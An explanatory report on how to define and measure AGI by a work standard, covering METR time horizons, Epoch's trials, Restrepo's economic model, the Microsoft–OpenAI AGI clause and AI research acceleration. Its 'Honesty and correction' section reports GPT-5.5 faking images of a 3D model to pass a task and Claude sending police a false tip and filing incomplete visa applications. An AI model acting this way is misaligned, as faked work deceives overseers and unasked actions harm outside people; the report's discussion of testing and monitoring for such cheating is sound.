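A low score is not good evidence against AGI on the average-knowledge-worker standard either, because the average knowledge worker would probably fail most of these projects too. They can't animate a video or design a house. The index tests for the combined skills of many specialists, like those of the imaginary worker who is as good as the average plumber, translator and bookkeeper at each of their jobs.

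### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures AI by how long tasks take people instead of using a list of occupations. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It doesn't measure how long the model works, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

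To calculate it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time t grows:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length t at which the formula gives a success rate of one half, and β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a β of about 0.8, and the curve then implies horizons for higher success rates.

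| Success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | About 4 minutes (implied) |
| 99% | About 30 seconds (implied) |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the others. Still, an employer who needs work to be right 95% of the time shouldn't plan around the 50% horizon.

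In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If the ratio between GPT-5's two measured horizons still held, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete five-hour tasks 80% of the time.

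The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had too few long tasks, which was part of the reason it added new ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

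Equal multiples of human time don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is also reason to distrust the implied 4-minute figure for GPT-5, which assumes a smooth curve between 2 and 30 minutes.

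Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects this inference. The professionals it compares AI with know no more about a task than a new employee or an outside contractor would, so they may get much less done in eight hours than someone who knows the project. The tasks are also tidy, technical ones that a computer can score, and agents do worse on messy tasks.

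The horizon is much shorter in some other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. According to Epoch AI, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, and a hundredfold difference would reduce a five-hour horizon to three minutes. Horizons for visual computer use still grew at about the same rate as the headline figures.

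A similar gap appears inside the AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the estimates from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability. But even a tenfold gap would make the METR-based horizon a poor forecast of how much of a real project an employer could hand over to AI.

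METR's results are therefore mainly evidence about one requirement for a drop-in remote worker, the ability to finish long pieces of work, and mainly in software. They hardly apply to the average employable human, who couldn't do most of the tasks. In a summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that it could fully automate AI research and development.

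### One employer's own work

Ho's February 2026 article criticises GDPval for going out of date almost immediately. Models had matched the experts within months, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Ho blames the need for tests that evaluators can run quickly and often, which favours tidy tasks with clear endings. The muted effects are weak evidence for Ho's account, because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology. Patwardhan and colleagues had made this point when explaining why they measured ability directly.

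Ho's own experiment is better evidence. He chose three tasks from his job and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote a newsletter article from survey data. After about forty comments over two rounds of feedback, the article still had so many small errors that Ho would have preferred to start again. Copying a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter's website went worst. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but invented the footnotes. At one point Atlas's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the draft to more than ten thousand subscribers.

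Ho gave AI a 10% chance of managing the website by the end of 2026, 5% for the article and 10% for the copying. He expected even odds on all three by early 2029, but didn't expect to lose his job then, because other tasks would take their place.

Newer models are clearly better at some of this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. The website might take a person several days, and METR's 27-hour horizon is more than three working days, so a model may now be able to complete that task on a good attempt.

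Epoch repeated the experiment on a larger scale in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee's work. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a chart that a human designer kept simple.

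A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces if a person had submitted it. That is a demanding standard, since editors revise most people's drafts, including Ho's. It would be fairer to compare the models' work with an employee's first draft.

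In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models, both released in November, and four others on Epoch's tasks. All six still fell short of the standard for employees, although the two new models lead Epoch's general index of AI ability.

Of these measurements, Epoch's comes closest to testing whether a firm could replace one of its own knowledge workers with an AI, because the firm sets the tasks and judges the results. But it covers a single research organisation, whose staff are probably more skilled than the average knowledge worker, so an AI could fail there and still succeed in many ordinary offices.

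The score also leaves out some of the progress. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the trial and now partly automates it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the average score could stay near 65% while the staff hand over more of their work.

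## Being able to do the work versus being used for it

Epoch stopped testing AI on basic charts once its staff had begun to use AI to make them. In that case AI was both able to do the work and used for it, but often only one of these is true. "AI can do a clerk's job" may mean that a system could do the work to the required standard, that it could do so for no more than a clerk costs, or that employers have it doing the work. People who define AGI by work differ on which of these they require. OpenAI's charter mentions only performance, Patel adds cost, and Miessler looks at whether companies are replacing workers.

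### Ability, cost and use

Suppose a system processes invoices as accurately as a clerk who earns $20 an hour, but the computing costs $200 an hour. The system is able to do the work, but no firm would use it. If the price halved every year, it would match the clerk's wage after a little over three years, so AGI would arrive about three years later under a definition that includes cost than under one that doesn't.

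Low cost doesn't guarantee use either. A system might advise clients as well as the average lawyer for a tenth of the fee, but it can't take the lawyer's place where the law allows only licensed people to give legal advice. A licensed lawyer could still check its work and sign it, and a firm that once needed ten lawyers might then need four. Under the licensing rule, the system's use would understate its ability but probably still reflect some of it.

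Employers may also use a system that does the job worse than people. A telephone company might replace its support staff with a chatbot that solves fewer problems, because the chatbot costs a twentieth as much and customers rarely change provider over one bad call. Replacement therefore doesn't prove that a system can match the average worker, since employers will accept worse work if it is cheap enough.

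### Arguments over measuring use

The main argument for measuring use is that outsiders can observe it and developers can't easily fake it. A developer can tune a model to a benchmark, but would find it much harder to persuade thousands of firms to keep paying for a system that fails at their work. Use also tests the unwritten parts of a job that GDPval and similar tests leave out, such as remembering what a client agreed to in March.

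Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed a very demanding version. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, he argued that the real test would be global GDP growing by 10% a year, which would double the world economy in just over seven years. Nobody could fake such growth, but it would require far more than capable AI, including power stations, factories and customers for whatever the machines produced.

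Smaller measures of use are easier to distort. A company that would have cut jobs anyway may give AI as the reason, because it sounds better to investors than falling sales. It is therefore harder to work out how many job losses were due to AI than to count the total.

The main argument against measuring use is that use can stay low for reasons unrelated to ability. The law may restrict it, as with the lawyer. Customers may also prefer a person even when a machine would do the work equally well, and firms reorganise slowly. The economic historian Paul David noted in 1990 that American factories took about forty years from the first central power stations to get half their mechanical power from electric motors, partly because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around steam engines. For reasons like these, Morris and colleagues hold that a definition of AGI should not require deployment.

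### Counting firms and counting code

The share of businesses that say they use AI is poor evidence about any work criterion, because it doesn't measure how much of their work AI does. A bakery whose owner asks a chatbot to word a job advertisement counts the same as an insurer that has handed its whole claims department over to AI.

A low share would be just as hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 had matched experienced professionals on GDPval's tasks by February 2026, so firms that still held back might be slow, or they might have noticed that doing well on separate tasks isn't the same as doing a job. A survey of this kind can't distinguish between these explanations.

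Measuring output is more informative, but the result depends on which output one counts. Suppose a software company's programmers start using AI and write three times as much code but release only 25% more products.

Each release now takes 2.4 times as much code as before. This could be because somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and test it, as Kremer's model of linked tasks would predict. Some of the extra code may also not be worth much.

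Whether AI meets a criterion can also depend on what one counts. If one credits the whole increase to AI, AI accounts for 67% of the code (2 ÷ 3) but only 20% of the releases (0.25 ÷ 1.25). It would therefore meet a requirement to do "most" of the work when measured by code but not by releases. This calculation is crude, because the programmers using the AI deserve some of the credit.

### Why people might keep jobs that machines could do

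In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) gives a reason why AGI might never be used for all the work it can do, even after laws change and firms reorganise. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, models an economy with AGI and a supply of computing power that grows without limit.

In the model, the economy gets each type of work, ω, from people, from computers or from both:

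X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω).

X(ω) is the total amount of work of type ω. L(ω) is the amount people do, Q(ω) is the computing power assigned to that work, and α(ω) is the computing power needed to replicate one unit of human work. If α(ω) is infinite, no computer can do the work. AGI exists once α(ω) is finite for every type of valuable work, even if α(ω) is very large. Physical work counts too, because Restrepo assumes that computers can control machinery and then treats Q as a bundle of computing power and energy.

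This definition is based only on ability. AGI makes it feasible to do all valuable work with computing power, but whether anyone does so depends on what else that computing power could produce.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, meaning that output can't keep growing unless the amount of this work also grows or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. All other work is called "accessory" in Restrepo's July 2025 draft and "supplementary" in the October version. The economy can keep growing while the amount of accessory work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

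The main result is that computers eventually do every type of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it, while some accessory work may be left entirely to people. To see why, suppose a unit of computing power produces $2 of output elsewhere in the economy.

| | Energy engineer | Waiter |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power to replicate one hour | 100 units | 20 units |
| Output given up by using it | $200 | $40 |
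| Value of an hour's work at first | $80 | $25 |
| Value after long growth | Above $200 without automation | Still below $40 |

At first people do both the engineer's and the waiter's jobs, because an hour of either is worth less than the computing power needed to automate it. As the supply of computing power grows, the rest of the economy expands and needs more energy. The number of engineers is fixed, so an hour of their work rises in value until it is worth spending 100 units of computing power to get another. Waiting at tables is much easier to automate, but the economy can grow without more of it, so it never becomes worth automating and people keep doing it.

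The engineers can also stay and work alongside the machines for $200 an hour, the value of the computing power they save. In the model, every skill keeps a positive wage, so there is no unemployment.

This is a serious problem for tests that count the jobs people still have. A forecaster who required machines to have replaced people in 90% of jobs would conclude that AGI had not arrived in Restrepo's economy, because everyone there still works, even though the model assumes that AGI has arrived. Counting the occupations that machines have entered would be better, but it would still leave out waiters, because machines have not entered that occupation.

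Labour's share of national income would be a more useful sign. In the model it falls towards zero, because total output keeps growing while wages can't rise above the cost of replicating the work. But it would be a late sign, and it can also fall for other reasons, such as weaker competition between firms.

A shortage of computing power could also keep use of AGI low for a while. Restrepo puts the world's total capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. If replacing a worker took as much computing power as a brain, the world's computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. The capacity estimate comes from a 2023 source, and companies have built many data centres since. A machine may also need far less computing power than a brain for most jobs. Still, the calculation shows how AGI could exist for some time without visibly affecting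 employment.

The model's treatment of the human touch is doubtful. Restrepo accepts that people may value a human therapist but argues that enough computing power can make up for the difference, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked empathy. This argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mostly want to get better, but less so for priests or footballers, because people partly want a human in those roles. If no amount of computing power could substitute for a human priest, α would be infinite for that work, and by Restrepo's definition AGI could never exist. A sensible definition would exclude work that customers value only because a person does it.

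### The Microsoft and OpenAI contract

Fletcher and Khan describe a large commercial agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. The agreement depended on AGI, so somebody might one day have to decide whether AGI existed. The agreement began in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The announcement described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert.

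The contract set a different standard. It became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition, which is the same as the charter's except that it refers to "a highly autonomous system" instead of "systems". Under the singular wording, OpenAI could not easily have claimed AGI by adding up the abilities of many separate programs. Neither definition includes a measure of "most".

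Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft had rights only to the technology before that point. According to The Decoder, the purpose was to keep a world-changing technology out of the sole control of one profit-driven company. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about these terms in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

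When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies reportedly added a second definition, "Sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights under this definition if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. Microsoft also had to approve the method for determining this. Its share of those maximum profits was $92 billion at the time.

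*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes The Information's original report of December 2024, which put the total profits for the earliest investors at about $100 billion. That report also refers to systems with "the ability to generate" the profits, but some later accounts left out the word "ability". An article in The Decoder, for example, said the systems needed to generate the returns, and concluded that the threshold could be many years away because OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. That conclusion holds only if OpenAI had to earn the money. If a credible forecast of profits was enough, the board could have declared Sufficient AGI while the company was still losing money.

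Profit is a strange measure of general ability. A program that did nothing but design drugs might earn $100 billion. A system that could do any office job might earn little if competition from equally good systems forced its price down to the cost of running it. So the same system could count as Sufficient AGI while it had a monopoly and lose that status when a rival caught up.

By 2025 AGI no longer seemed a fantasy, and the clause was causing conflict. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and Microsoft wanted the clause removed. Altman was suggesting that AGI was within sight, while Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and proposed the test of 10% growth. Both may have been sincere, but each man's view also suited his company. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about OpenAI declaring AGI too early. As one compromise, the companies discussed replacing AGI with "artificial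 superintelligence", which would have raised the threshold without making it easier to measure.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) did not announce who would sit on the panel or what test it would use. The agreement also reduced the effect of the panel's decision, since Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, and it could end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods before 2030.

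The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but two months later they made the payments independent of it. Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that OpenAI would keep paying the same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that this ended the AGI clause. They are very probably right, but the announcement does not mention the research methods, so a small part of the old condition may survive.

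| Terms | Test for AGI | Who decides | What AGI would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to new technology |
| 2023, as reported | Also "Sufficient AGI": able to generate the investors' maximum profits | OpenAI's board, using a method Microsoft approves | Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue payments, some exclusive rights and, before 2030, access to research methods |
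| April 2026 | None announced | Nobody | Nothing announced |

Courts can often apply vague contract terms such as "reasonable care" because they have many earlier cases to guide them, but no court had decided what "most economically valuable work" meant. The clause caused little trouble while both companies thought the question would never come up. Once that seemed possible, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, and the wording could support either. Both could have claimed to be right about the desk system in the earlier example, which did 60% of the work by pay but 40% by headcount.

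An expert panel could have ended such a dispute, but only by choosing a measure that the companies had never agreed on. Writing an exact test into the contract in 2019 would also have been risky, because models improve quickly. A test that looked impossible then might have been easy by 2023 for a system nobody would call AGI. The companies ended up with dates and a cap on payments, which are easy to check.

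The 2019 clause was meant to stop one company from controlling a world-changing technology, and that required a test of ability. By the time a system had visibly taken over most work, or earned $100 billion, the company licensed to sell it might already have controlled it for years. Dates can't serve this purpose either, though they work well for dividing revenue.

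## What a worker standard leaves out

OpenAI and Microsoft had no agreed way to tell when a system met their definition of AGI. But even a work standard that everyone knew how to apply would leave a lot out, because very different systems can meet it. One system might be slightly better than an average clerk at every office task. Another might be brilliant at mathematics, run as a million copies and sometimes deceive its manager.

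### Uneven abilities

The early-2025 essay on what people do at work joked that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had found a proof of the hypothesis. It dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community as having "full confidence" in it.

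*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, also mentions a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum computers.

In the same month as the Riemann proof, Hong found that none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for its own staff. Claude Fable 5 also failed most of the freelance projects it was tested on. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that by July it did acceptable work on 16.1% of the Remote Labor Index's projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out. A second AI agent helped it by playing a demanding client and sending poor work back. American export controls cut the evaluation short after 218 of the 240 projects, and counting the other 22 as failures would lower the score to 14.6%. Newer models may do better.

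An average score hides a jagged profile, in which a system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Suppose ordinary people score 50 on each of ten tasks. One system scores 60 on all ten, while another scores 100 on six and 0 on four. Both average 60, but the first is a passable assistant on every task, while the second can take over six tasks completely and is useless for the other four.

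Supporters of work criteria can answer this problem with a coverage requirement, which handles weaknesses well but ignores strengths. If a definition requires a system to reach the human standard on 90% of tasks, only the steady system passes, because perfect scores on six tasks cannot make up for failing four. But in the general form of a work criterion, pass(t) is 1 whether a system barely matches the average mathematician or proves something that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. A system that designed excellent vaccines but couldn't arrange a meeting might fail the criterion and still matter more than most systems that passed.

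"Average" sets a minimum and does not describe the machines likely to meet it. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, yet they expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many of them.

### A worker that can be copied

Software differs from an equally skilled worker. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that all grow with computing power. In the examples here, the system is exactly as skilled as an average insurance clerk.

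| Advantage | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of input and output | It reads a 300-page claim file in seconds |
| Speed of thought | It considers a claim faster if the firm pays for more computing power |
| Memory | It keeps every policy document in mind at once |
| Independence from any one machine | It moves to a newer computer and carries on |
| Perfect copying | The firm starts 500 more clerks, all with the same experience, on the morning after a flood |
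| Sharing of experience | One copy learns to spot a new kind of fraud and passes this on to the others |

The ability in the last row is still mostly a prospect. In an early 2026 post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra observed that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job, which limits what each copy can pass on to the others.

A system of only average skill would still have extraordinary effects, because it could work faster and longer than a person and be copied. Suppose each copy works five times as fast as a clerk and runs for all 168 hours of the week instead of 40. Each would do the work of 21 clerks, and a million copies would do the work of 21 million, roughly the number of people employed in Canada. Hiring that many clerks would take decades and raise their wages, while starting the copies might take a few weeks and would lower wages.

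Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast the number of copies of an AI system could grow. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. After ten years at that rate, effective computing power would be 10 billion times greater. For every copy that can run today, more copies could then run than there are people.

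Projections like this depend heavily on the growth rate. If effective computing power grew fivefold a year, it would increase over the decade by a factor of about 10 million, which is a thousand times smaller. Genewein and colleagues also point out that companies might use much of the extra power for larger models or AI research instead of more copies.

Running more copies of a system does not make up for a skill it lacks, because a million copies with the same blind spot will all miss the same tumour. The number of copies that can run also depends on chips and electricity, so someone who defines AGI by ability can reasonably leave it out. But a wage forecast needs to include how many copies firms could run and at what price, because the same system would have little effect on employment if computing power were as scarce as in Restrepo's calculation.

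### AI research might come first

A system that could do only AI research would cover a tiny share of all jobs. If 10,000 of 160 million workers do this research, that share is about 0.006%. But the system could help build better systems, which might then learn the other jobs. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study from METR, refers to economic models in which automated research compresses many years of AI progress into months.

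Some forecasters object to thresholds that cover the whole economy. They argue that by the time machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the events that forecasts were supposed to help people prepare for will already have happened.

The best evidence that this process has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment.

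METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

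The size of the acceleration is quite uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave accelerations of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The index also mostly covers tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

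Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger boost to the researchers. Progress comes partly from more training compute, which AI assistance did not speed up, so software has to improve by more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal importance,

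rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the boost needed today at about ten times.

Cotra compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. Hiring nine more researchers would not have the same effect, because ten people have to divide up the work and wait for one another. An AI that only matched an average new recruit at the company would not have that effect either.

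The tenfold figure depends heavily on the model. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and so mattered more than experiments, improving software 2.5 times as fast would take 3.7 times as much labour, not 6.25. Anthropic's staff report a roughly twelvefold boost, which fits Cotra's estimate, but people may overrate how much a tool helps them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

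Some experts doubt that any of this leads to full automation. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, summarises a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It contrasts people who expect fully automated AI research with people who see AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. METR's results make the mundane view harder to hold, since ordinary software tools had not previously doubled the rate of progress. However, the results don't show that AI can choose research questions without people.

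The same company's models can be judged to meet one threshold but not another. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, roughly doubling the previous rate. In early November the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it had already done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that their catastrophic risks were low. By Epoch's standard, however, Anthropic's best public model still could not do the work of a small research organisation's staff.

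How much this matters depends on how long after research other work is automated. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's estimates to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They expect that at some point in 2027 an AI company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If they are right, a definition based on knowledge work might be met only a few months after research is automated, while one that included physical work could be met years later.

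The objection is to covering the whole economy, not to using work as the test. AI research is also a job, so someone worried about runaway progress can base the standard on that job alone, as definitions of an automated coder or researcher do.

### Work without a wage

A count of jobs or wages leaves out unpaid work such as caring for a relative, raising children or running a village library as a volunteer. Including this work can change whether a system meets the standard. Suppose the people of a small town do 1,000 hours of paid work a week and 800 hours of unpaid care, housework and volunteering. A system that can do 600 of the paid hours and none of the unpaid ones can do 60% of the paid work but only a third of all the work. If the unpaid hours are valued at what it would cost to hire someone, say $15 an hour compared with $25 for paid work, the system can do about 41% of the work by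 value, which still isn't "most" of it.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that choosing paid work as the standard for AGI is a value judgement. It calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "healthy". Calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it, so anyone who defines human-level intelligence has to decide which human activities are worth matching. OpenAI chose activities with economic value. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar went further with a test that requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. A person who failed that test could still be an excellent nurse, parent or judge.

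Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply the same criticism to Levels of AGI, which looks beyond economic value but leaves out physical tasks. They think the paper favours the mental over the physical without explaining why. They accept value judgements, since no definition can avoid them, but object when a company or research group presents its choice as a technical matter, because people outside the field then have no reason to think they should have a say.

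This is a convincing case for stating the choice openly, though someone forecasting job losses can still count only jobs. The criticism is stronger when a company uses the same definition to describe the purpose of its technology, because caring for one's own father then doesn't count as an achievement.

Adding all unpaid activity to the task set would create the same problem that priests and footballers create for Restrepo's definition. Most people would gladly let a machine do the laundry, but a machine can't take a parent's place at a child's school play, and voting and jury service are meant to be done by citizens. A sensible list would leave out activities whose value depends on who does them.

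### Honesty and correction

An employable person is presumably trustworthy as well as competent, but a criterion that compares only finished work can miss dishonesty, because a dishonest result passes if nobody notices.

This has happened in tests of paid work. 新智元 describes a modelling project in the Remote Labor Index for which GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model. A grader could detect the fakes only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. AI graders often failed to do such checks properly and overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. A firm that relied on one AI to supervise another might therefore never have found out.

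Some failures affect people outside the company. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Anthropic report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. Claude gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet. An employee who sent the police a false tip would probably lose the job, even if the rest of their work was good.

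Copying makes trustworthiness more important. If one bookkeeper in a hundred would steal given the chance, a firm with a hundred bookkeepers can expect about one thief, and the other 99 may catch them. If the firm instead runs a hundred copies of one AI system, it may find that either none of them would steal or all of them would. Copies in different situations would not all behave alike, but their faults would still be much more correlated than those of a hundred strangers.

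There is still a good case for leaving honesty out of the definition. An accountant who embezzles can be competent at accounting. If AGI had to be honest, a system that could do every job but deceived its owners would not count, and rules written for AGI would not apply to the system for which they mattered most. OpenAI's charter is therefore right to define AGI by performance alone and treat safety separately.

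The case is much weaker for Altman's co-worker "that you could hire" or for a drop-in remote worker, because these definitions are about employment. An evaluator could test for some of what employers want by including tasks where cheating would raise the score and counting any cheating as a failure. The evaluator could also change the instructions or cancel the job halfway through, and check whether the system complied. A system that behaved well only because it recognised the test would still pass, so a firm would also need to monitor the system's ordinary work.

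### Which omissions matter for which purpose

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that people should forecast different milestones for different purposes. Cotra is interested in whether AI could take over the world, and for that purpose proposes the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, one that could maintain its computers and make more copies indefinitely if every human died. That milestone would not help an accountant decide whether to retrain.

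The accountant can ignore most of these omissions. Their career doesn't depend on whether AI can prove theorems or care for the elderly, but AI's price and the number of copies matter a great deal. A hospital choosing a system to write discharge letters should care most about how it performs on its worst tasks and whether it admits mistakes. A government deciding how much to spend on care homes needs to count unpaid care, because a daughter who gives up work to look after her father is part of the supply of care.

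For anyone regulating AI companies, the most serious omission is the early automation of AI research. This omission also undermines OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI, which is meant to prevent a reckless final race. Whoever automates AI research first may win that race long before any system does most economically valuable work. The promise would typically take effect about two years before AGI. That might be early enough if AI masters office work and research in the same year, but not if it can't do "most" work until robots are ready a decade later.

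## Levels of AGI and other graded scales

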